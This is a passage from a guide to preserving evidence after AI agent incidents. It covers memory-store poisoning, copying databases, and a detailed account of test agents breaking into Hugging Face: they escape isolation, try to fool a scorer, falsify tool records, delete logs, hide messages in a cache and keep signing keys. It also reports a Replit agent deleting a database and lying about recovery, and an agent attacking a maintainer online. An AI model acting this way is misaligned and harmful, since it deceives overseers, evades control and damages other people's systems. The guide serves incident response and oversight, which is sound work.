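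After exporting the store, the responder can run the agent's recorded query on a copy and compare the results with those in the transcript. A match suggests that the settings are right and the relevant entries haven't changed. If the results differ, something has changed since the incident.

### An entry that a merge removed

Consider an agent that handles refunds and uses a vector store as its memory. The store contains two entries about approval:

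| | Entry 17 | Entry 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Refunds under $50 need no approval. | Refunds under $500 need no approval. |
| Source | company policy | an email from a customer |
| Confidence | 1.0 | 0.6 |

On Tuesday at 14:00 the agent searches its memory, receives entry 41 and refunds $480 without asking anyone. At 02:00 on Wednesday a scheduled job merges entry 41 with a nearly identical entry. At 09:00 a responder exports the store.

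What the responder finds depends on how the job merges entries. Munirathinam's format has three strategies, which going by their names would work like this:

| Strategy | What the export contains |
|---|---|
| Keep the canonical entry, here 17 | the correct policy |
| Merge the content | one entry with both limits |
| Keep the highest confidence | the correct policy, because entry 17 has the higher value |

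With the first or third strategy, the export makes it look as if the agent had the right policy and ignored it. The company might then work on the model or the prompt and leave open the route by which a customer's email became a memory. The second strategy keeps the false limit visible but may lose the record of where it came from.

The responder can look for entry 41 in several places:

1. The transcript contains its text if the agent searched its memory through a tool call. This is the best source because it also proves that the agent received the entry.
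2. The store may still have the hidden row, if merging only hides entries.
3. A log of merges may give the identifiers and the time.
4. A copy of the database files may contain the deleted text.
5. A backup from Tuesday night would hold the store as it was before the merge.
6. The customer's email may still be in the mailbox.

Sources 2 to 5 can show that the entry existed, but not that it influenced the agent. To test whether it could have, the responder can restore entry 41 to a copy of the store and rerun Tuesday's query with the same settings. If entry 41 ranks first, it plausibly influenced the agent. If it ranks outside the top *k*, the agent probably didn't receive it, and the responder should look for another cause.

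Testing a restored entry can also help rule out the store as the cause. In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's hypothetical case, the financial firm tests a suspicious entry from its own store and finds that it doesn't reproduce the agent's behaviour, which points the investigation towards the model.

### Copying the files without changing them

#### Stop every writer

The responder should suspend the harness and anything else that writes to the same files, such as subagents, scheduled tasks, memory generation and file synchronisation. Closing the visible window may not stop the writing. In the Hermes harness, for example, a background gateway writes the sessions and the chat windows are only its clients, according to Nous Research's *Session Storage*.

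#### Copy the whole directory

Copying only the main file of a SQLite database may miss the newest messages. Many programs, including OpenClaw, write changes to a separate write-ahead log before adding them to the main database. The log has the same name as the database with `-wal` at the end, and there may be a companion file ending in `-shm`. Other SQLite databases use a file ending in `-journal`, and a database copied without its journal may be damaged.

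OpenClaw tells users to stop its gateway before backing up its state. This produces a clean backup, but a normal shutdown usually merges SQLite's write-ahead log into the main database file and deletes the log. For evidence, it is better to suspend the process and copy everything, then stop the gateway and make a second copy. The first copy resembles what a power failure would leave, which SQLite can recover from.

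Settings such as `CODEX_HOME`, `CLAUDE_CONFIG_DIR` and `CLAUDE_CODE_TMPDIR` can move the directory from its default location, so the responder should check them first. The copying tool should preserve timestamps and include hidden files.

#### Hash the originals and the copies

The responder should hash every file before copying it, then hash both the original and the copy afterwards. If an original's two hashes differ, something was still writing to it, and the responder should find that program and copy the file again. The notes should include all the hashes. Matching hashes prove that the files haven't changed since the first hash, but someone could have edited them earlier.

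#### Work on the copy

Viewing the original data can change it. A database viewer may merge the write-ahead log into the main file when it closes. Opening an old chat in OpenClaw can move its history from the `cold` folder back into the database, and OpenClaw's repair commands can rewrite the database or import old files. The responder should keep one copy untouched and analyze another on a machine where the harness is not running with live credentials.

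The write-ahead log can help recover deleted material. OpenClaw writes deletions to the log first, so the main file may still contain the deleted rows. The responder can make two working copies and open one with its log and the other without it. The copy with the log shows the latest state, and the copy without it may still show a deleted transcript or memory entry. That copy can mix older and newer pages, so the responder should check anything found there against another source.

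## What evidence survived in investigated incidents

Few agent incidents have a public record detailed enough to test the ranking. The best documented, as of early October 2026, is the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The intruders were agents that OpenAI was running in an internal test. Hugging Face, OpenAI and a group of outside reviewers have each published an account, and each had access to different evidence.

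### The Hugging Face intrusion

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI meant to keep them off the internet and isolated from one another. The dates below come from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 July | After an earlier compromise, OpenAI takes an internal server offline and preserves its storage |
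| 8 July | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt server |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were involved in the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |

OpenAI made its discovery a week after the intrusion ended. On 17 July it had contacted Hugging Face only as a customer, to ask whether the incident affected its data. Three days later, its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files from an outside storage account that the agents had used. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Hugging Face had also found the storage account and the name of an OpenAI server.

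Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail. It shows that a credential can still help responders after it stops working, because the match linked two separate investigations. Comparing hashes would have made the same link without either company sending the other a secret.

### What Hugging Face rebuilt

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared three days after the intrusion ended. The company already had a log of more than 17,000 events, but it didn't know which model had driven the agents. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the summary of its later reconstruction, which explains where the log came from:

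1. The agents had taken over a code sandbox on another company's cloud service and were directing the intrusion from it. The sandbox belonged to one of that service's customers.
2. While shutting the agents out, Hugging Face retrieved some of their logs from the sandbox.
3. It matched the log entries to shell commands and to answers submitted to the test.
4. The agents had split up and encrypted many of their payloads. Hugging Face deciphered most of them with the help of GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run.
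5. It compared the results with its own logs from the systems that the agents had reached.

The timeline of the Hugging Face intrusion contains about 17,600 actions in some 6,280 groups, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. According to the daily totals in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 7,677 of the actions, or 44%, fell on 11 July.

The 17,600 actions are a minimum, because Hugging Face recovered only some of the logs. OpenAI's agents also reached Hugging Face's data by other routes, such as a public service that takes screenshots of web pages. Those requests probably left no trace in the sandbox.

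The recovery depended partly on luck. Hosts often delete sandboxes within hours, but this one still had logs going back four days. A victim also can't normally count on getting access to a machine that belongs to someone else's customer. Without that access, Hugging Face would have had to work mainly from its own logs.

#### What the logs did not show

The recovered logs were a good record of what the agents did but a weaker record of their motives. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. The outside reviewers, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that most of the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

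The reviewers used a model to label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. The labels showed an interest in the scorer for 97 agents and an interest in solutions or other agents' records for 89. The main motive was labeled as the scorer for about 60 agents and as solutions or records for about 30. The reviewers did not have time to check these labels carefully.

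Hugging Face's summary also refers to a single agent, but the reviewers counted roughly 700 that took part. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI contributed to the summary, so it did not rest on Hugging Face's evidence alone.

#### Files left in public

The agents also left evidence in public repositories, which they used to pass commands and results to one another. *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion*, by the security company HiddenLayer, analyses more than 500 files from these repositories. Because the files were public, HiddenLayer could study part of the intrusion without access to either company's systems. Such files last only until someone takes them down. OpenAI correctly preserved the public files on the outside storage account before removing them.

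### What OpenAI held

OpenAI had the transcripts of the agents' sessions, including their full reasoning text, which its customers don't normally receive. It also had the message board the agents had used to communicate.

#### Transcripts stored outside the sandbox

OpenAI recorded the transcripts separately from the log files inside the agents' containers. Many agents edited or deleted those local files to hide how they had obtained an answer, but this did not affect the transcripts. If OpenAI had kept only the local files, the agents could have destroyed the best evidence of their reasons.

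OpenAI had set up this recording beforehand, so the conversation part of the assembled context was still available weeks later. Dehghantanha and Homayoun place assembled context second of nine in their order of volatility.

#### The message board in a package cache

The board was inside Artifactory, a server that stores copies of software packages so that sandboxed programs can install them without internet access. Agents left messages there as directory names in a cache. OpenAI copied this cache on 20 July, the same day its responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages.

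The copy held about 20 million files and directories. About 1.2 million had names starting with "zz", which the agents used to mark messages. From these, the reviewers extracted around 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, many of them split across hundreds of entries.

People usually treat package caches as disposable because software can download the packages again, so a responder could easily have overlooked this one. Neither published ranking lists package caches, though in AI Investigations' order they would fall under records at the services the agent used, which is fifth of seven.

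OpenAI had nearly missed an earlier message board. On 27 June its responders traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages. On-call staff advised that the run could continue. When the server failed a week later, the response leaders still didn't know that the board existed or why it mattered. They preserved the server's storage anyway, which shows the benefit of the 2002 advice to collect first and analyse later.

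### What the reviewers saw in six days

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the evidence OpenAI gave the three investigators. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits.

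| Visit | Transcripts available | Share of the relevant activity covered |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | about 80 at first, then about 200 more | unknown at the time |
| 5–6 August | about 285 | roughly 30%, by OpenAI's later estimate |
| 15–16 August | about 1,300 | a bit over 90% of message-board activity |

They received the full copy of the message board late on the last day of their first visit.

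Much of the improvement came from how OpenAI chose the transcripts. It had selected the early ones by searching for signs of particular steps in the intrusion, such as the names of vulnerabilities. For the third visit, it mainly took every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the board's location. An outside investigator should ask for transcripts selected by a simple rule like this, because anyone can check the rule and it doesn't depend on what the company already suspects.

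#### Testing whether a set of transcripts is complete

The reviewers used the board to check the transcripts. They picked 100 messages at random and had an AI agent look for the action that wrote each one.

- For 93 messages, it found the action.
- For six more, it found an agent that was probably responsible, but not the action.
- For one, it found no agent.

If 93 of 100 sampled messages match, a 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 86% to 97%. The test can't detect an agent that took part in the intrusion without using the board, because the messages and most of the transcripts came from a search for board activity.

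Two of the missing actions were from one agent whose container had reset. The reset returned the container to an earlier state and erased recent entries from the agent's transcript and context, but the messages it had already posted stayed on the board as cache entries. In its later reasoning, the agent mentioned finding messages under its own name that it had no record of sending.

Using a separate method, the reviewers estimated that resets had erased 3–4% of the agents' activity after they found the board. Other transcripts stopped early for unknown reasons. The losses the reviewers could explain came from resets, not a retention limit.

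#### Missing times

The transcripts included approximate start and end times but no timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI told the reviewers that reconstructing them wasn't feasible with the time and computing power available.

The reviewers worked around this by finding places where an agent happened to learn the real time, for example by running the `date` command, and estimating the times in between. If the 100th entry showed 10:00 and the 200th showed 11:00, they would estimate 10:30 for the 150th. A single slow command can make such an estimate wrong, so they checked the method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls and found it accurate in most cases.

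#### What stayed out of reach

The reviewers could not run the internal model that had driven most of the activity. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The weights survived, as their place near the durable end of the ranking suggests, but the reviewers couldn't use them to rerun the model on a rebuilt context.

The reviewers also saw only one transcript from before OpenAI rebuilt the Artifactory server on 6 July, and no board activity between 26 June and that date. OpenAI told them the gap contained no critical steps, but they could not verify this. OpenAI had preserved the old server's storage, so some of the missing evidence may still exist.

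Readers of the published report see less than the reviewers did. OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public, and it limited quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30 snippets, compared with more than 100 in the private version. It also removed details of how often containers reset and how agents studied the resets. The reviewers say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, but they acknowledge that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outside reviewers affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

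### Records that the agents could alter

In at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, agents had falsified tool calls, so the recorded command or output didn't match what happened. In one, the agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST". The reviewers found only small, obvious tests of this kind, but they point out that more careful falsification would be harder to find.

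OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records changed the logs its graders and monitors read. This is hard to reconcile with the reviewers' finding. The reviewers may have read transcripts that are separate from those logs, but neither report settles this.

An investigator can still catch this kind of falsification by reading the transcript from the beginning, not only around the harmful action, because the agents had to take visible steps to set it up. A log from a system the agent didn't control, such as Hugging Face's own platform, is a better check on whether a command ran.

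Agents could also have altered the board. The reviewers saw agents try to delete messages but found no successful deletions by 13 July. On 19 July, a day before OpenAI copied the board, agents gained administrator access to the cluster running Artifactory. The reviewers think it unlikely that agents changed the record in any important way, but can't rule it out.

### Keys that outlived their sessions

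On 13 July, agents obtained a signing key for Artifactory. Six days later, agents running a different internal model in a separate test found the key in a part of the cache that anyone with access to the server could read, along with the means to decrypt it and code for forging tokens. They used these to create a new token and regain administrator access.

The agents that took the key had copied it to shared storage, so it remained there after their sessions ended. If an agent has held a signing key, a responder should replace the key, search every place the agent could write to, and record what they find.

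On 20 July OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had set up. On 9 July Artifactory had issued agents one-year access tokens, set to expire in July 2027.

### Reading what survived

Both investigations had more evidence than people could read. Hugging Face tried to analyse its log with commercial models, but the providers' safety systems blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. It switched to running GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log inside the company. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of days.

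The reviewers used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, mostly on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents made mistakes that the reviewers missed for some time, and an early version of one chart left out a large amount of data. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the intrusion, and the reviewers say they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

Before an incident, responders should therefore choose and test a model that can read attack logs. They also need to keep the raw records so that someone can check the model's findings.

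### Three smaller cases

#### Replit, July 2025

Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of an app that Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building, although he had told it to make no changes. The agent then told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried the platform's rollback function and it worked.

The false statement could have done more damage than the deletion if Lemkin had believed it and started again, because platforms don't keep old database versions forever. The case is a strong reason to test an agent's claims about recovery before acting on them. A responder should copy the damaged database before restoring it, since a rollback can overwrite evidence of what the agent changed.

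As in the OpenClaw inbox case, the public evidence from the Replit incident consists mainly of the user's own screenshots and posts. Replit hosted the agent, so it was in the best position to have any more complete records.

#### Matplotlib, February 2026

An agent running on OpenClaw submitted a code change to Matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. The agent then published a blog post attacking him.

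Published text was the main evidence. The proposed change and the discussion were on GitHub, with GitHub's timestamps, and the blog post was public. These records were enough to establish what the agent's account had done and in what order, without access to the machine the agent ran on, but not whether a person had told the agent to write the post.

An anonymous person later came forward as the operator. According to Shambaugh, this person denied directing the post, shared the file that set the agent's personality, and said the agent had switched between models from several providers. If that is true, no single provider had a full record. Only the operator could supply the session transcript, which might show whether anyone had prompted the post.

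#### Attackers' session logs, 2026

*Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* (2026) describes a server whose owner found an intruder using it to attack other organisations. The owner copied the intruder's working directory before cleaning the machine. The intruder had installed Claude Code and Codex there, so the directory contained full session logs, with the intruder's prompts, the tool calls and the models' reasoning, probably in summary form.

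The server's owner had the instructions and could see what a person had asked the agents to do, which is almost the opposite of Hugging Face's position on 16 July. The logs survived because the intruder left them on the owner's server and the owner copied them. Reinstalling the server before copying the logs would have erased them.

### The cases compared

These four cases show that particular kinds of evidence can survive or be lost, but not how often. The sample is small, and people are more likely to publish an account of an incident when enough evidence remains to explain it. The companies involved also chose much of what to release.

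None of the evidence in the table came from a copy of process memory, which is near the top of both rankings. Most of the evidence survived because a person or program had saved it outside the agent's process before anyone stopped the agent or cleaned the machine.

| Case | What survived | By whose doing | Who could reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | agents' transcripts, with gaps | OpenAI's systems recorded them outside the sandboxes | OpenAI, and the reviewers on site |
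| Hugging Face | message board | OpenAI copied the cache on 20 July | OpenAI, and the reviewers on site |
| Hugging Face | some agent logs from an outside sandbox | Hugging Face retrieved them during its response | Hugging Face |
| Hugging Face | files in public repositories | the agents published them | anyone, until their removal |
| Hugging Face | signing key and forging code | earlier agents left them in the cache | later agents, then OpenAI |
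| Hugging Face | model weights | OpenAI encrypted and stored them | OpenAI, under restriction; not the reviewers |
| Replit | chat screenshots | the user posted them | anyone |
| Replit | earlier database version | the platform's rollback function | the user and Replit |
| Matplotlib | blog post and GitHub discussion | the agent published them, and GitHub kept the discussion | anyone |
| Matplotlib | personality file | the person claiming to be the operator shared it | anyone, after its release |
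| Attackers' session logs | full Claude Code and Codex sessions | the server's owner copied them before cleaning | the owner, and the analysts who received the copy |

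## A worked collection at five minutes, six hours and three weeks

The incident below is fictional, including its people, companies and times. In three versions, the same responder, Joan Pettit, starts work five minutes, six hours or three weeks after the incident.

### The incident

A furniture supplier uses an agent to answer its support email. The harness and the agent's code run in one sandbox, a small virtual machine rented from a hosting company. The agent has a vector store of notes about customers and a credential for the support mailbox.

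On Tuesday 8 September 2026, the hotel Harbour House emails to ask for its order history. The agent looks up the hotel's contact details in the vector store and runs a script that builds a spreadsheet. At 14:00 UTC it sends the file, which includes staff names and phone numbers, to another hotel, Harbourside. At 14:04 Harbourside's manager replies that the file isn't theirs. Owen Marsh from support phones Pettit, who looks after the agent, and she starts the collection at 14:05.

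The host shuts the machine down at 14:15, after 15 idle minutes. Downloading files doesn't count as activity on this host, so Pettit can't keep the machine running by copying from it. The support console drops its copy of the conversation two minutes after the shutdown. The host deletes the machine's disk five minutes after the shutdown and its log output after ten. A daily job merges similar notes in the vector store at 15:05.

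### Five minutes: which captures fit

The host's dashboard can download the whole machine's memory, which takes 12 minutes, but not the memory of a single process. Pettit has four other things to capture. The table counts minutes from 14:05.

| Capture | Takes | Deadline | Finishes, strict deadline order | Finishes, without the memory image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full memory image | 12 | 10 | 12, late | not attempted |
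| Session export | 2 | 12 | 14, late | 2 |
| Sandbox files | 6 | 15 | 20, late | 8 |
| Runtime logs | 1 | 20 | 21, late | 9 |
| Vector-store copy | 5 | 60 | 26 | 14 |

If she works in strict deadline order, she saves only the vector store. The memory image takes 12 minutes and the machine has ten left, so the image cannot finish, and the three captures after it miss their deadlines, the logs by one minute. If she skips the image, she saves the other four and finishes at 14:19. The Moore-Hodgson procedure drops the image at its first step.

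Giving up promptly on a failed capture also helps. If Pettit starts the image but abandons it when the machine shuts down at minute 10, she still has just enough time to save the session export, and can then save the logs and the vector store, which makes three of the five.

The last column also shows how long Pettit can delay the captures and still meet every deadline, which Menezes and Plaxton call the slack. She subtracts from each deadline the total capture time of everything due by then, and the smallest result is the slack. The results are 10, 7, 11 and 46 minutes, so she can spend up to seven minutes on something else first. She uses two of them to disable the agent's access to the mailbox.

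An extra capture fits if it takes no longer than the smallest result at its own deadline or any later deadline. A memory copy due by minute 10 could have taken up to seven minutes, or five after the work on the mailbox. Copying only the harness process's memory usually takes less than a minute, so it would have fitted easily if Pettit had administrator access to the machine.

### Pausing the sandbox or adding a second person

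The shutdown at 14:15 sets four of the five deadlines. If the host lets customers pause a machine and read its memory and disk while it is paused, Pettit can postpone the shutdown. The table allows one minute for the pause. It keeps the deadlines for the console and the logs, since she can't be sure that either service treats a paused machine as running.

| Approach | People | Captures saved | Finished at minute |
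|---|---|---|---|
| Strict deadline order | 1 | 1 | 26 |
| Strict deadline order | 2 | 4 | 14 |
| Skip the memory image | 1 | 4 | 14 |
| Skip the memory image | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Pause first | 1 | 5 | 27 |
| Pause first | 2 | 5 | 14 |

Working alone, Pettit pauses the machine, exports the session, saves the logs and copies the vector store. She leaves the memory image and the sandbox files until last because the pause protects both. With Marsh's help, she can take the image while he does everything else.

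Adding a second person doesn't save the memory image without a pause, because a single download still takes 12 minutes. With Marsh's help, though, following the strict order does much less harm, since he can work through the other four captures while Pettit waits for an image that will fail.

A failed pause would take about a minute, and she has much more time than that to spare, so pausing is worth trying. But if the host might restart the machine in response to a pause, she should export the session first.

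### The evidence log

AI Investigations recommends recording the UTC time, the person, the action and the reason for every step. This log adds a hash for each file and follows the version in which Pettit works alone and can't pause the machine. The hashes are invented too, and the table shows only their first eight characters. A real log needs all 64.

| Time (UTC) | Action | Person | Hash | Reason |
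|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:04 | Took a call from Marsh: Harbourside has another hotel's file | Pettit | none | First report |
| 14:05 | Started this log; laptop clock is 3 seconds ahead of UTC | Pettit | none | Lets others correct the times |
| 14:06 | Saved a screenshot of the agent's mailbox permissions | Pettit | 4be1907c | The page may change after the next step |
| 14:07 | Disabled the agent's mailbox access without deleting it | Pettit | none | Stops more emails and keeps the entry |
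| 14:07 | Decided against a memory image | Pettit | none | It needs 12 minutes and the machine has 8 |
| 14:09 | Exported the session from the console | Pettit | a03fd25e | Holds the agent's messages and tool calls |
| 14:15 | Copied the sandbox's files | Pettit | 71c8e6b4 | Include the script and the spreadsheet |
| 14:16 | Saved the runtime logs | Pettit | d95a0e13 | Give the time of each tool call |
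| 14:21 | Stopped writes to the vector store and copied its files, including the write-ahead log | Pettit | 2f6b83ca | The 15:05 merge would change the notes |
| 14:24 | Asked the model provider to keep the requests from 13:45 to 14:15 | Pettit | 8e17d40b | It normally deletes them after 30 days |
| 14:30 | Wrote down what he saw and did, before reading the export | Marsh | 5ca2f91d | His memory will fade |
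| 14:40 | Moved copies to restricted storage; all hashes match | Pettit | as above | Records who holds the evidence |

The second entry for 14:07 records why there is no memory image, which someone will probably ask about months later. If Pettit finds a mistake in the log, she should correct it in a new line and leave the old one unchanged.

Brezinski and Killalea warn that a collector may have to testify about these steps years later. They suggest recording the terminal session automatically and storing the recording separately from the evidence. They also want a record of every later transfer, including the shipping number.

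Pettit's archive now contains the leaked spreadsheet. Brezinski and Killalea say that collecting evidence should not give people access to information they couldn't normally see, so she should limit the archive to colleagues who already have access to customer records.

AI Investigations recommends a list of open questions as well as the inventory of the agent's access. Pettit asks whether anyone at Harbourside opened or forwarded the file, whether the agent had misdirected earlier emails, and what else it could reach.

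#### What Pettit can answer

The session export shows that the agent searched for Harbour House and received a note with Harbourside's address. The vector-store copy shows that the note dates from 20 August and came from an email in which Harbourside announced its new address. The software had filed the note under the wrong hotel. The script and the spreadsheet show that only Harbour House's data went out.

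AI Investigations lists five explanations: a malfunction, outside manipulation, an agent pursuing a goal nobody gave it, operator error, and an incident that didn't happen as reported. The August email is an ordinary notice with no instructions for the agent, so a malfunction fits best. Operator error may have contributed, since somebody let the software turn customers' emails into notes without a check.

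### What remains at each arrival

The table shows what Pettit would find in each version of the story if nobody had preserved anything before she started.

| State | After 5 minutes | After 6 hours | After 3 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox memory | present, until 14:15 | gone | gone |
| Conversation in the console | present | gone | gone |
| Sandbox files | present | partial: the emailed spreadsheet | partial: the emailed spreadsheet |
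| Runtime logs | present | gone | gone |
| Vector store as it was at 14:00 | present | partial: merged notes and a backup | gone |
| Requests held by the model provider | present | present | present for nine more days |
| Received and sent email | present | present | present |
| Prompt, settings and model version | present | present | partial: people have edited them |
| Witnesses' memories | present | partial | partial |

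The model provider row assumes that the provider keeps requests for 30 days, Anthropic's standard period for business customers, and will release them.

### Six hours

Suppose Harbourside's manager doesn't reply until the evening and Pettit starts at 20:00. She should still disable the mailbox access first, because the agent has been answering email in new sandboxes all afternoon.

None of the remaining evidence is due to disappear within the hour, so Pettit has time to copy it all. The larger risk is that a colleague corrects a note, deploys a new prompt or deletes the embarrassing email from the sent folder. She should ask everyone to leave the system alone before she copies anything.

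The sent folder shows what went out, when and to whom, and the attachment shows whose data it was. Finding out why is harder because the 15:05 merge combined the wrong note with an older one and kept the older address, so the vector store now looks correct. The company's nightly backup, made at 02:00, still contains the wrong note.

Pettit can rerun the agent's search on a restored copy of the backup, as in the refund example. If the wrong note comes first, it probably caused the mistake. The provider's copy of the request could settle whether it did, because the harness would have sent the search result to the model.

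She can no longer check how the script worked. She also can't tell whether the sandbox contacted any other addresses, unless the host kept a network log.

On some services, Marsh could have kept the sandbox alive for her. A script that repeatedly requested an OpenAI container's details from 14:05 would probably have preserved the files until 20:00, but perhaps not until the following evening.

### Three weeks

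In the last version, nobody tells Pettit about the email. Harbour House hears about it from Harbourside and complains on 29 September.

Pettit's most urgent step is to ask the model provider to keep the 8 September requests, which it will otherwise delete on 8 October. The first message should ask only for that, because getting approval to release them could easily take longer than the nine days left.

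The mailbox still has the emails the agent sent and the original request from Harbour House, which she can check for planted instructions. She couldn't do the same for a web page the agent might have read. Harbourside's August notice is there too, but without the note it only suggests how the mix-up could have happened. The company keeps seven nightly backups, so the last one with the wrong note disappeared in mid-September.

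Usage records may help confirm the sequence of events. Metadata like Microsoft's could show that the agent's account opened Harbour House's orders shortly before it sent the email, but not why the agent chose the address.

Rerunning the agent would be a poor substitute for the missing records, since the prompt, the notes and perhaps the model have changed. Gruber and Hilgert suggest classifying each action as directly instructed, derived from an ambiguous instruction, started by the agent, or indeterminate. If the provider can't supply the requests, the choice of address is indeterminate.

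Pettit's report should state her confidence in each finding separately, as the financial firm does in Dehghantanha and Homayoun's hypothetical case. She can be highly confident about what the agent sent and to whom, but should have low confidence that a wrong note caused the mistake.

If the agent had run in Anthropic's Claude Code on an office computer with default settings, its transcript would still have been there on 29 September. Pettit could then have answered most of the questions she had been able to answer at five minutes.

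### A one-page collection order

This order is for a responder working alone on an agent that may still be running. A second person can take steps 9 and 10 from the start.

1. **Write down the time in UTC** and start the log. If anyone is in physical danger, make them safe before collecting anything.
2. **Stop the harm** by the mildest method that works, usually disabling the agent's credentials at each service. Take a screenshot of the permissions first if there is time.
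3. **Find out what will erase evidence next**, such as an idle limit, a scheduled job or a planned deployment. Postpone it, or pause the sandbox.
4. **List the captures** with the time each will take and its deadline. Strike out anything that can't finish.
5. **Record the details that take seconds**: the model's name and version, the harness's version, the session and sandbox identifiers, running processes and open connections.
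6. **Save the session** with screenshots, the terminal's scrollback and an export. If the harness is already frozen, leave it frozen and skip the export.
7. **Copy the memory** of the harness and any local MCP servers, if you know how and it fits.
8. **Copy the files**, in this order: in-memory files, scratchpad files, runtime logs, transcripts, settings and rule files. Then copy the vector store, after stopping the programs that write to it.
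9. **Send preservation requests** to the model provider, the sandbox host and the services that the agent used.
10. **Ask witnesses to write their accounts separately**, and save emails, posts or code that the agent sent out.
11. **Hash everything**, make a second copy on restricted storage, and work only from that copy.

The deadlines in step 4 override the order of steps 6 to 8. A vector store that will merge its notes in five minutes comes before a transcript that will last a month. A responder who arrives late should still start at step 1, because the agent may still have working credentials.

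### Four mistakes and how they show

| Mistake | What it can destroy | Signs in the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Restarting the agent | process memory, unsaved conversation, old logs and transcripts | the process started after the incident; the session has a new identifier; old files stop at a sharp cutoff |
| Questioning it first | older messages, if the harness compacts | a "why did you do that?" message after the incident; new tool calls; a compaction entry soon afterwards |
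| Imaging memory before exporting the session | the conversation, and anything else with a short deadline | a long gap in the log; an export that is empty or missing; no harness among the image's running processes |
| Copying a live database | the newest entries, or the whole copy | no write-ahead log in the copy; an error about a malformed database; the newest entry is older than the incident |

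#### Restarting

Restarting can delete files as well as memory, because of the startup cleanups described earlier. dev.ua, citing The Register, reports that Claude Code users complained on GitHub about losing transcripts this way. Anthropic replied that its documentation explains the 30-day limit and that old transcripts are a security risk. If the oldest transcript dates from almost exactly 30 days before a restart, the cleanup has probably run.

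Current versions of OpenClaw delete archives of reset and deleted conversations at startup and once a minute after that, if the operator has set an age limit for them. A responder who finds such a limit should copy the archives before starting the program.

#### Questioning

If the agent was questioned after the harmful action, the earlier part of the transcript is still useful, and the responder should mark where the questioning begins. The agent may also have saved its explanation as a note. Anyone who later finds the note in the vector store could mistake it for something the agent knew before the incident, so the responder should check its creation date.

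#### Imaging first

Taking the memory image first is the right choice when the host can save a snapshot in seconds, but a mistake when the image takes longer than the session will last. Capture tools can also alter files on the disk. *Assessing the Impact of Memory Acquisition on Key Windows Artifacts* (Devine, 2026) investigates how much the files change and whether the choice of tool matters. If the responder has to run a capture tool on the affected machine, it is usually safer to export the session and copy the small files first.

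#### Copying a live database

A damaged copy may open without any error, so the responder should also compare its newest entry with another record. If the transcript shows that the agent saved a note at 13:58 but the newest note in the copy is from 13:40, the copy is incomplete or something has removed the note. While the original still exists, the responder can stop the programs that write to it and copy it again, this time with its write-ahead log.
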